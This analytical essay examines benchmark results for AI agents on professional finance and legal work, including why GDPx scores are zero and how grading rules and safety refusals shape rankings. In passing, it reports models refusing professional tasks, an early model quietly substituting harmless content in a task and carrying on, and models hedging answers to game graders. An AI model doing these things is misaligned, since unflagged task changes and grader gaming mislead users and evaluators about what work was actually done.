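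SecureBio tested OpenAI's models on a set of high-risk biology requests with the classifiers off. Earlier test versions of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every time, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. These results suggest a more complicated history than OpenAI simply teaching the new model to refuse things that the old one would have done if its classifiers had allowed it.

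So GPT-6 Astra could already decline dangerous requests, but in normal use its classifiers would often have intervened before anyone could see it do so. In the safety report Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also says it changed when its new models refuse high-risk requests, after finding the models less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). This change may explain some of the refusals Kan and colleagues noticed. But SecureBio's requests were probably much more dangerous than GDPx's professional tasks, so a 100% refusal rate on them can't be taken as the rate on GDPx.

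SecureBio also observed that the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then carried on. This behaviour is hard to classify. A grader who checked only the final answer might record a failure, even though the model had avoided part of the task for safety reasons.

If the new, "weaker" classifiers block fewer of GDPx's tasks, they may have become more permissive or better at recognising legitimate work.

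The change could matter to professional users even where it doesn't affect the GDPx score. SecureBio notes that developers can turn off classifiers for customers they trust. That removes the classifier's block, but if the model itself declines the task, it may continue to do so.

### Which ranking is right, and how much a refusal costs

Kan and colleagues think either kind of ranking is defensible. Classifiers limit what people can get done in fields like cybersecurity and biology. If a filter blocks a security team's request, the team gets no finished work, however capable the model is. But if the ranking is meant to measure intelligence, Kan and colleagues feel it is unfair to penalise a model for refusing a task on safety grounds.

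Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that credits models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It includes the harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score. The index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. GDPx's tasks represent professional work, so a refusal there is more likely to be a loss to the user, although a developer might still accept that loss to prevent misuse.

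The complaint about unfairness is also valid only if the model would have completed the task had it tried. On a benchmark this hard, it usually wouldn't have. For example, two hypothetical models might each complete two tasks, fail eight and refuse ten in a pass-or-fail domain of 20 tasks, so both would score 10. If neither refused anything, the weaker model might fail all ten tasks it had refused, while the stronger one might complete six of them.

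| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with refusals counted as zero | 10 | 10 |
| Score with refused tasks left out | 20 | 20 |
| Score if the model attempted everything | 10 | 40 |

Refusals lower the stronger model's score by 30 points and leave the weaker model's unchanged, but the published scores would be identical. Excluding refused tasks from the calculation, as SecureBio does, would overstate the weaker model's ability and understate the stronger one's. Working out the bottom row would require running the same tasks with the safeguards off, because the number of refusals alone is not enough.

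A rough calculation still gives an idea of the scale. If a model refuses a share $r$ of a domain's tasks and would have completed a share $p$ of those, then under the same pass-or-fail grading

$$\text{points lost in the domain} = 100 \times r \times p$$

Opus 5.5 averaged about 14.7 outside finance and law, so 15% is a plausible value for $p$, although refusals may already have lowered that average. If we also assume a refusal rate of 40%, a model would lose 6 points in a domain. Losing that much in all three domains would lower its GDPx score by 18 / 11 = 1.6 points. GPT-6 Astra finished 1.3 points behind Carbon at launch, so a loss of this size could have kept it out of second place if Carbon lost nothing to refusals.

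By the same calculation, a model that would have completed 15% of the tasks in each of the three domains, but refused every one, would lose 45 / 11 = 4.1 points. Refusals can easily change the order of the leading models, but on these assumptions they are not the main reason that scores are so low.

For choosing a model for security or biology work, the score in that domain is more useful than either overall ranking, if the user has the same access SemiAnalysis had. The shorter ranking is a better guide to general ability in the other eight domains. Neither ranking measures what the models could do in cybersecurity, biology or alignment if nothing stopped them.

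### Why refusals do not explain the zeros in finance and law

Kan and colleagues attribute the zero scores in finance and law to task difficulty. They don't list either field among those where safety classifiers sometimes intervene, and they keep both in the ranking designed to reduce the classifiers' effect.

The pattern of scores also fits their explanation. Refusals differ greatly between developers, and Kan and colleagues think this helped Google's models win in biology. In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero, including models from companies with quite different safeguards. Refusals could produce that result only if almost all of the models refused almost all of the tasks. Refusal counts were not available, so some models may have refused occasionally, but occasional refusals wouldn't explain the zeros.

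In late November, Kan and colleagues switched to partial grading for these two domains. That change would also have been pointless if the models had refused the work, because a refused task scores zero under partial grading too.

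## Finance and law: what the zero scores record

Kan and colleagues cover the launch results for finance and law in one sentence. They write that the tasks are so challenging that "basically every model scores exactly 0".

A score of exactly zero means the model failed every attempt. In a domain of average size, a model makes 57 attempts, three at each of 19 tasks. One pass is worth about 1.8 points, so a zero can't be a smaller positive score rounded down.

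"Basically" leaves room for exceptions, but the names of any models that scored above zero were not available. Readers can't identify such a model from the overall scores either, because a single pass would add only 1.8 / 11 = 0.16 points to its total.

In finance and law, a score can be read as a success rate. Grading there is binary, so the domain score is the percentage of attempts that pass, and a model at zero completed none of the tasks to the required standard. The total can't be read this way, so press reports were wrong to treat 12% as a success rate. Le Fil IA omits the two zeros from its summary, but it comments that GDPx measures the gap between knowing how to answer and finishing a real job. That description fits finance and law better than domains with partial grading.

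Kan and colleagues' sentence is about the launch models and one set of tasks in each field, so it doesn't show that AI models in general can't complete legal or financial work. Older models complete some of the tasks on another legal benchmark, which also has a strict pass rule.

### What the tasks involve

No information was available on what the finance and legal tasks require, which files come with them, how many there are or what counts as a pass.

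Chakra, the legal data partner, is probably Chakra Labs, a company that sells tasks on which AI developers train their agents. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* sets out what the company considers a good task. It should resemble what users will really ask for, and an agent shouldn't be able to pass by exploiting a weak check. The check itself should be reliable enough to give the same result next year as today. As for difficulty, a model should have less than a 30% chance of solving the task at least once in five tries. If the tries are independent, that limit corresponds to a success rate per try of

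$$1 - 0.7^{1/5} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7%. A legal domain built to this standard could therefore have very low scores without anything being wrong with it. But Chakra Labs also wants tasks at the edge of a model's abilities, and tasks that nearly every model fails every time are past that edge. The company was writing about training, where a model learns little from a task it never solves. A benchmark that is supposed to stay useful for several generations of models has more reason to include such tasks.

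*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives a more concrete idea of what a long legal task can look like. It describes LAB, a benchmark of 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. LAB is separate from GDPx, and Chakra's tasks may be quite different.

In one LAB task, a law firm's client plans to buy a fictional software company for $458 million. A partner asks the agent to find every change-of-control provision, meaning a clause that takes effect when a company gets a new owner. The agent has a folder containing eight important contracts and other documents, such as an annual report. It has to work out which documents are relevant, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

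The agent passes only if its memo meets all 57 criteria, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents. One criterion is that the memo notes that a particular licence stops being exclusive after the takeover. Others are harder, such as adding up the client's total financial exposure and reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently.

### How nearly correct work can score zero

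The calculation for SWE-CoWork's tests applies to any list of independent criteria that an agent must meet in full. With $k$ criteria, each met with probability $p$,

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^k$$

The table shows how quickly this falls as the list gets longer.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 10 criteria | 50 criteria | 84 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
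| 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 18.3% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 43.0% |

An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion in a 50-criterion task scores 95 points on average under partial grading and 7.7 under binary grading. If that chance improves to 99%, its average partial score rises by four points and its average binary score by more than 50. Binary scores on long tasks can therefore stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

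We don't know whether GDPx's finance and legal tasks work this way. The pass condition might be a list of criteria, a correct final figure or a grader's overall judgement. But SemiAnalysis later regraded both domains with partial credit, so the tasks probably have parts that a grader can score separately. The same arithmetic can apply even to a task with a single final figure, if the agent reaches the figure through a chain of steps and a mistake in any step makes the figure wrong.

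Suppose every GDPx finance task had 50 independent criteria and a model met each with a probability of 87%. It would pass about 0.1% of its attempts, and its chance of at least one pass in 57 attempts would be about 5%. If all 20 launch models were this good, about one would score above zero, which is what "basically every model scores exactly 0" might describe. The published result is therefore as compatible with models that do 87% of the work correctly as with models that do 10% of it correctly.

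### Why real criteria break the formula

Real criteria aren't independent. In the takeover task, each legal issue has between four and nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that overlooks the issue fails all of them together, and an agent that understands it will probably meet most of them. This kind of dependence makes a full pass more likely than the formula suggests, because the failures bunch together in some attempts and leave others clean. At $p = 0.95$, the formula gives a 5.4% chance of meeting all 57 criteria. If the criteria for each of the nine issues always passed or failed as a group, the chance would be

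$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

Real criteria also differ in difficulty, which pushes the pass rate below the formula's prediction instead. Suppose an agent always meets 49 of a task's 50 criteria and never meets the last one. It averages 98%, so the formula predicts a pass rate of 36.4%, but the agent never passes. SWE-CoWork's agents behaved a little like this when they passed more tests without finishing more assignments.

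Results from other benchmarks suggest that missed criteria often bunch together in the same tasks. Surge AI, a data company, tested models on 100 tasks that require reading complicated PDFs from ten fields, including finance and law. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average and met all of them on 25% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, the model would pass 25% of tasks in full only if each had about five criteria. With ten criteria each, the expected rate would be 7%. Newer models do somewhat better. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives Gemini 4 Neon the highest rate of full passes, at 33.4%.

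Models also pass some LAB tasks, which have about 60 criteria each and more than 75,000 in total. When Artificial Analysis first ran its own version of LAB, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 14.2% of the tasks, and the next best models did so on 7.5%. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* reports a rate under 10% in aggregate for the leading models tested. If the 60 criteria were independent, a model would have to meet each one 96.8% of the time to pass 14.2% of the tasks.

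Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which presumably do at least as well on legal work. If nearly all of the newer models score zero on Chakra's tasks, a long list of criteria is probably not the whole explanation. Chakra's tasks may require harder legal work. They may also contain one or two criteria that almost no model meets, either because they are very difficult or because the pass condition is unreasonable.

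Failed attempts can also differ greatly in how close they come to passing. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) covers the company Rox's test of 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most leading models averaged 85% to 91%, but the leading systems fully completed only about 30% of the work. Ten of the 49 models never completed a task. In revenue operations, one part of the benchmark, completion was "close to zero". A category can evidently score almost nothing on a test where the best models get most of the work right.

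Many failures are much larger on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis. Its tasks imitate projects that last several weeks, and the agent has to find what it needs in thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%, so a reviewer couldn't fix the work with a small correction.

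If GDPx's finance and legal failures are like Rox's, the models could be close to passing. If they are like those in the worst third of AA-Briefcase, better checking of the final document won't be enough.

### Whether nearly correct work deserves credit

Grupen and colleagues defend strict grading by arguing that a report that finds "eight of ten risks is not 80% useful", because the missing risks could change the terms of the deal or emerge after it has closed. In the takeover task, if one of the nine legal issues accounts for six of the 57 criteria, a memo that misses it completely can still earn 51/57, or 89%, under partial credit. The client might then buy the company without knowing that an important contract is about to end.

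One error can do as much damage in finance. A simple way to value a company that produces a steadily growing amount of cash is

$$V = \frac{C}{r - g}$$

where $C$ is next year's cash flow, $r$ is the return investors require and $g$ is the yearly growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million, a required return of 9% and growth of 3%, the company is worth about $167 million. If an agent enters 5% for growth and gets everything else right, the answer becomes $250 million. The spreadsheet may contain fifty correct entries and one wrong one, but a buyer who relied on it would overpay by half.

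Partial grading can also give too much credit for the easy parts of a job. LAB's criteria include formatting and citations as well as conclusions, so an agent could get many points for a well-presented memo with poor legal analysis. Giving important criteria more weight could reduce this problem, but someone would then have to decide how many correct citations make up for one missed risk.

The same mixture of criteria is also a problem for binary grading. When a task passes only if it meets every criterion, a formatting mistake fails it just as a missed risk does. A partner who received an otherwise excellent memo with one wrong severity rating would correct the rating and use the memo. Partners do this with junior lawyers' drafts, and Grupen and colleagues modelled LAB on that relationship.

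The value of such a draft depends on how easily the reviewer can find the error. Suppose a memo would take a lawyer six hours to write. If a colleague can check the agent's draft in two hours and fix it in 15 minutes, the firm saves three hours and 45 minutes. But the reviewer doesn't know in advance what is wrong. They can spot a wrong sum by reading the memo, but to be sure that the agent didn't overlook a clause, they may have to reread all of the contracts, which could take most of the six hours. The argument that errors are quick to fix is therefore much weaker for omissions than for mistakes in what the agent wrote.

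Strict grading also magnifies mistakes by the grader. LAB's criteria can be applied by another language model. If that model wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a memo met, a flawless memo with 57 criteria would pass only

$$0.99^{57} \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of the time. Under partial grading, the same mistakes would cost it one point out of 100. Grading errors of this size couldn't produce a domain of zeros if models often did flawless work, because many attempts would still get through. A criterion with a wrong reference answer could, since it would fail every correct attempt at that task. GDPx would need such a fault in nearly every finance and legal task for this to explain the zeros, so it is at most a partial explanation.

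Lawyers can also judge the whole document. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes an evaluation of its own product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. Experienced attorneys preferred the AI's answer to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. Attorneys can prefer a document that would still fail a long checklist, because the expert's answer may have gaps too. The comparison shows how the AI performs relative to a person, but not whether either document is safe to use.

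Thomson Reuters and Harvey both have a commercial interest in how people measure legal AI. Thomson Reuters reports a favourable result for its own product. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that Harvey is also a market participant, and that LAB's definition of legal work product depends on choices. The all-pass rule is one of those choices. It suits work that goes out without review but is too severe for a first draft that a lawyer will check.

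When a test is so hard that every model scores zero, binary grading can't rank the models. It also can't show whether a new model is better than the last one unless the new model passes a whole task.

Partial grading provides that information. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available credit. This score gives later models a baseline to improve on and shows that the leaders' work had some value. It doesn't show how many of the finished pieces Epoch AI could have published.

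### The 26 November ranking with partial grading

For the late November leaderboard, Kan and colleagues used partial grading "to get more signal" from finance and law, and they left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The main leaderboard includes all 11 domains and uses the default grading.

| Ranking | Domains | Grading in finance and law | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, full | 11 | Binary | Claude Opus 5.5 |
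| Launch, shorter | 8 | Presumably binary | Not available |
| 26 November, full | 11 | Binary | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 26 November, alternative | 8 | Partial | An OpenAI model |

Kan and colleagues write that OpenAI is in first place "either way". The scores in the alternative ranking were not available, and neither were the separate partial scores for finance and law. Those two sets of scores would best explain the zeros. Partial scores around 90 would mean most attempts nearly succeeded, while scores around 10 would mean the models were far from succeeding.

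The decision to switch suggests that some models earned partial credit, in different amounts, since identical scores wouldn't help rank them.

Of the four leaderboards, the alternative one is the only one where finance and law are likely to affect the order much, and their effect could be large. Suppose model A averages 25 in the six other domains and model B averages 22. With finance and law at zero, A leads by 18.8 to 16.5 over the eight domains. If partial grading gave A 40 in both finance and law and gave B 55, B would lead by 30.3 to 28.8.

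$$A = \frac{6 \times 25 + 2 \times 40}{8} \approx 28.8 \qquad B = \frac{6 \times 22 + 2 \times 55}{8} \approx 30.3$$

B moves ahead, although neither model has completed any finance or legal tasks. Someone who wants finished work would prefer the first ranking, but the second might suit someone who expects to edit the results.

A model could rank differently on the alternative leaderboard than on the main one because of the new grading, the missing domains, or both. To isolate the effect of grading, SemiAnalysis would have to rank the same eight domains under each rule. OpenAI still leads when the rule changes, so its lead, at least, is not a result of the default grading in finance and law.

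No information was available on whether any of the newer models scored above zero in finance or law under binary grading. GPT-6.2 Astra's total of 19.3 doesn't show whether it did, because large gains in other domains could account for the whole increase. But Kan and colleagues still called finance and law "extremely difficult" in late November and wanted more signal from them, so the binary scores were probably at or near zero for most of the new models too.

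## How the same models score on other finance and legal tests

In autumn 2026, models that scored at or near zero in GDPx's finance and legal domains did far better on several other finance and legal tests. GPT-6 Astra earned more than half of the credit on investment deals that take a person about 27 hours, and it passed almost three-quarters of a set of corporate-law tasks. These tests differ from GDPx in how they grade the work, how long the tasks are and which models the task writers were trying to beat.

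### DeepFinance: deals that take 27 hours

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) came out on 5 November, four days after GDPx. It has 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity, the business of buying and selling whole companies. Each task takes a human professional an average of 27.1 hours. The agent gets a short request and about 19 files, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets, some of which contradict each other.

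Finance professionals wrote an average of 84 criteria per task. Some criteria cover the final figures, and others cover whether the agent found the right evidence and whether that evidence supports its assumptions. Graders look at the agent's steps as well as the finished document. A task's score is the percentage of criteria met, averaged over ten attempts.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 57.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (54.8%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (54.6%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (54.3%). There are too few tasks to separate these four statistically. GPT-6 Astra's 95% confidence interval, for example, runs from 49.5% to 66.2%. Eleven of the 13 models on GDPx's site also appear in these results, and all of them scored 26.4% or higher.

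In one task, the agent has to recommend a price for buying a company called Corliss and show how it reached that figure. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million later if two new parts go into production. The buyer's investment committee meets that afternoon.

One of the decisions is whether to count future earnings from the new parts. Both parts need the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each must then pass its own field trial, with a 90% chance. The probability that both reach production is

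$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$$

The buyer's pricing rules set a threshold of 80%, so the earnings don't count. An agent that considered one part alone would get 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is above the threshold, and might wrongly include them. The valuation multiplies yearly earnings by about 8.7, so every $100,000 wrongly included would raise the estimated value by about $870,000, even if the later arithmetic were correct.

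Hahn and colleagues often saw agents calculate correctly from wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents did the calculation of how much a company could borrow properly but started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task about drug royalties, they applied the payment caps and milestone rules correctly to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel. When a finance chief and an analyst disagreed, agents made little effort to find out why.

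Agents also failed to use important evidence they had found. The Corliss sale documents let the buyer choose the completion date. If the buyer picks 1 April 2026, just after the third anniversary of a share issue, the shareholders divide the money differently. The price needed to give one group its required $18.5 million in cash then falls from $52.058 million to $50.803 million. The frontier models missed this saving in every attempt, although in several they noticed that the buyer could choose the date.

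Under the strictest binary grading, an attempt scores zero unless it meets every criterion. One of this task's 136 criteria requires a recommended price between $50.80 million and $50.81 million. Agents that missed the saving would almost certainly fail that criterion, so the frontier models would all score zero on the task. Results on the other 20 tasks might be different, but Hahn and colleagues report only average credit, not how many attempts met every criterion.

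A partial score can also make an agent's reasoning look worse than it was. Hahn and colleagues warn that one wrong earnings figure can make the debt capacity, fees, valuation and investors' returns wrong too, so an agent may fail many criteria because of a single bad choice.

### Financial research and tax work

Scores are higher on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests the research that financial analysts do. On 19 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 with 69.47%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56%. The number of tasks, the grading rule and the time a person would need were not available. The models' working times don't show how long a person would need, since Fable 5.2 took three and a half minutes per test and Opus 5.5 took 33 minutes for almost the same score.

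Several models took both this test and DeepFinance:

| Model | DeepFinance | Finance Agent v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | 60.43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 67.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6% | 67.28% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.4% | 67.66% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 29.8% | 67.54% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 27.3% | 65.43% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26.4% | 56.84% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first on DeepFinance but 31st on Finance Agent. Inkling 2 Small, a cheap model from Thinking Machines, nearly matches Opus 5.5 on Finance Agent but trails it by 25 points on DeepFinance. A score in the high sixties on Finance Agent is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a long deal. Finance Agent also seems to miss what GDPx measures. GPT-6.2 Astra's GDPx score is twice GPT-6 Astra's, but its Finance Agent score of 60.75% is only 0.3 points higher.

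Tax work involves both finance and law, so it is a useful comparison for the two GDPx domains with zero scores. The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has 50 assignments for agents, such as preparing returns, reviewing old filings and advising clients. The median assignment comes with 30 files, and one has 123. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate at 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%.

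The 5% tolerance makes this rule much easier to pass than one that requires every criterion. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 84 criteria would pass 1.3% of its attempts if all were required, but about 59% under Surge AI's rule, which would require 80. One stray error per document is therefore unlikely to explain the low pass rates on the tax assignments, unless each assignment has fewer than 20 criteria, in which case a single miss would exceed the 5% tolerance.

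Surge AI describes a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. She can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if she has lived there for two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, as the agent told her, but she loses the exclusion around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed. GPT-6 Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Opus mentioned it in all five.

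Running GPT-6 Astra again would probably not have helped Anna. If failures on GDPx's tasks are similarly consistent, a model's three attempts at a task are far from independent.

If each model made five attempts at every assignment, the three leaders passed 27, 24 and 23 of 250 attempts, so their order means little. In another assignment, Opus 5.5 told a separating couple, without checking, that they weren't legally married, and based its retirement advice on that assumption. The same kind of error occurred in DeepFinance, where an unchecked input made the later work unreliable.

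### APEX-Agents: high scores under strict grading

Binary grading doesn't always produce scores near zero. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The researchers built it at Mercor, which sells expert-made data and evaluations to AI developers. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a client project and producing its emails, documents and spreadsheets. They then wrote tasks for an agent to solve using those files, which averaged 166 per project.

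The 160 law tasks include legal research, contract review and due diligence. Their writers estimated that each would take a professional 2.4 hours. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, but tasks have just 4.57 criteria on average, and the writers included only those essential to the answer.

Vidgen and colleagues also checked that people could do the tasks. Experts who had not helped write them completed 96 from scratch, across all three professions. They took 1.37 hours on average, less than the estimated 1.70, and found minor problems in 10% of the tasks. Mercor then fixed these problems.

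Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* includes an example task about a shipping accident. The agent has to write a memo on the maximum liability of two companies under the US Oil Pollution Act, using a summary of claims, the relevant law and a survey of the ship. The three criteria are the exact figure for each company, one of which is $56,709,300, and the conclusion that the two are equally liable. The task takes careful legal work, but an agent has far fewer ways to fail it than LAB's takeover memo, which has 57 criteria.

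Mercor scores the law tasks under both grading rules, so the effect of strictness is visible for once:

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.9% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 71.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 71.9% |

GPT-6 Astra scores 15.5 points lower under the strict rule. If its misses were independent, it would pass only about 58% of the tasks, so the misses must cluster in the same tasks here too. All three models were also in GDPx's launch ranking.

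Finance results on APEX-Agents are even higher. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in investment banking in November, with 86.9%, and Gemini 4 Argon first in law, with 76.7%. Both figures appear to be the share of tasks passed in full. The banking tasks are shorter, though. Their writers estimated 1.36 hours each, and many require a single number, such as an updated earnings figure.

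### How much of the rise on APEX-Agents is real

The top score on APEX-Agents more than tripled in nine months, but Mercor changed the test along the way.

| Date in 2026 | Leader | Tasks passed | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Original |
| Before September | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% | Original |
| 8 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 1.1 |
| Late September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | 1.1 |
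| Late October | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 1.1 |

The 49.6% comes from Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an outside run, puts the same model at 47.1%. So about half of the rise from 24.0% to the 75.5% in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* happened before version 1.1. The other half reflects both better models and a different test. Another model has since taken the lead with the 82.4% reported in Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

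*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mercor revised the test because models had learned to hedge by giving several answers where the task called for one. The old grader only checked whether the right answer was present, so hedging raised scores. In version 1.1, a hedged answer to a criterion earns no credit. Experts also reviewed the tasks three times and added information to the files until each task had one clear answer. Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession, half the original number.

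The hedging penalty lowered some older models' scores by more than 20%. Bennett and colleagues write that clearer task specifications raised scores overall, but they don't say by how much. Mercor also changed the software that lets the models use tools, and its *Benchmarking methodology* lists three runs per task, down from eight in the January paper.

The scores of one old model, GPT-OSS-120B, give a rough idea of the combined effect. It is an open-weight OpenAI model, which means that anyone can download it and that the released version stays the same. It passed 7.8% of the law tasks in January and 12.2% on Mercor's later law leaderboard, a gain that can't come from a better model. Its odds of passing (passes divided by failures) rose by a factor of 1.64. If the changes had helped January's best law model by the same factor, its score would have risen from 25.9% to about 36%, which is still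 about half of GPT-6 Astra's 73.4%.

The top law score rose by 47.5 points. On this estimate, roughly ten of those points came from changes to the test, and most of the rest came from better models. The estimate is shaky because it relies on a single weak model. The later law leaderboard also still gives the original count of 160 tasks, so it may not reflect every change in version 1.1.

Training may also have affected the scores. Mercor published the original tasks with their criteria and answers in January, and later models could have been trained on some of that material. Mercor forbids developers to train on the new version.

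Even in the newest results, models are inconsistent from run to run, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on their work. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models in September, and it passed all four runs on 56.3% of the tasks. Bennett and colleagues saw models search the project's messages and work out the instructions in one run, then not look for them at all in the next.

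### Legal questions with missing facts

An APEX-Agents project contains everything the agent needs, if it looks in the right places, but clients who ask a lawyer for advice often leave something out. Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, built SG-LegalClarify to test whether models detect missing facts. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* that lawyers wrote 1,100 questions about Singapore law. Of these, 760 have two versions, one complete and one with important facts removed, which makes 1,860 scenarios.

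For example, someone caught speeding asks what penalty to expect. The answer depends on the vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points, and the model can ask a simulated user for these facts.

Answers can earn partial credit, with 12,546 grading criteria across the scenarios. The best of 19 models met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search and 77.8% with it. Sehwag doesn't name that model, and no estimate was available of how long the scenarios would take a lawyer. They are probably much shorter than the tasks in GDPx's legal domain, because they are questions to answer.

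Without web search, models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion in only 55.6% of attempts, a wrong one in 32.1%, and none in 12.3%.

Models were particularly weak at recalling the correct legal rule, meeting only 56.5% of the criteria that required it, even with web search. This may be partly because the test covers Singapore law, and Singapore's statutes differ from the English common law on which its legal system draws. Models might do better on American law.

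Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* covers research across several areas of US law and gives credit only for answers that satisfy every requirement. Gemini 4 Carbon led on 5 November, passing 55.77% of the tasks on this narrower kind of legal work.

OpenAI sells a product for the same market. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for professional legal work, and has a section on improving its performance on complete legal workflows. The scores, tasks and grading rule were not available, and any scores would be OpenAI's results for its own product.

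Vals AI runs LAB, Harvey's benchmark of long legal tasks, using tasks that Harvey keeps private. At least one model presumably scored zero there too, since Vals AI's discussion of the results singles out models "with a nonzero final score". Vals AI publishes the share of individual criteria met alongside the final score. Artificial Analysis has since made its own version of LAB stricter. A document that meets every criterion now scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support.

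### What could explain the gap

The table puts the main results next to GDPx's. Human times for APEX-Agents are the writers' estimates for the original version.

| Test | Grading rule | Human time per task | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFinance | Partial, 84 criteria on average | 27.1 hours | 57.6%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Not available | Not available | 69.47%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
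| DAYJOB: Tax | Binary, pass at 95% of criteria | Not available | 10.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| APEX-Agents, investment banking | Binary, about 3 criteria | 1.36 hours | 86.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| APEX-Agents, law | Binary, about 5 criteria | 2.4 hours | 76.7%, Gemini 4 Argon |
| SG-LegalClarify | Partial, mandatory criteria | Not available | 77.8% with web search, model not named |
| Legal Research Bench | Binary | Not available | 55.77%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
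| LAB, Artificial Analysis' first run | Binary, about 60 criteria | Not available | 14.2%, Claude Fable 5 |
| GDPx finance and legal | Binary | Not available | 0 for nearly every model |

The grading rule could account for the whole difference between DeepFinance and GDPx's finance domain. Agents that meet 58% of 84 criteria on average will rarely meet all of them, and none of the frontier models would have passed the Corliss task. The same applies to SG-LegalClarify, which also gives partial credit.

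GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 pass more than 70% of APEX-Agents' law tasks under an equally strict grading rule, so GDPx's zeros must be partly due to the tasks themselves, not just the rule.

Task length may explain the differences in scores. Among the tests with binary grading, pass rates are high where a task takes an hour or two and has a handful of criteria, and low on LAB, where the list of criteria is long. If GDPx's tasks are about as long as DeepFinance's and are graded all-or-nothing like LAB's, scores close to zero would be unsurprising.

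The scores probably also depend on when the tasks were chosen. APEX-Agents' task writers could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered and revise the tasks accordingly, so the tasks were hard for the models of late 2025. GDPx's partners aimed their tasks at models released most of a year later. It is therefore fairer to compare GDPx's launch results with APEX-Agents' first results, from January, when the best model passed 25.9% of the law tasks and the worst passed 7.8%. GDPx's zeros are more extreme even in that comparison.

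Bad luck with a small set of tasks is possible but unlikely. Suppose that a GDPx domain had 19 tasks, that each one had the same 10.8% chance of being within the models' reach as an assignment in DAYJOB: Tax, and that every model could do exactly the same ones. The chance that none of the 19 was within reach would be

$$(1 - 0.108)^{19} \approx 0.11$$

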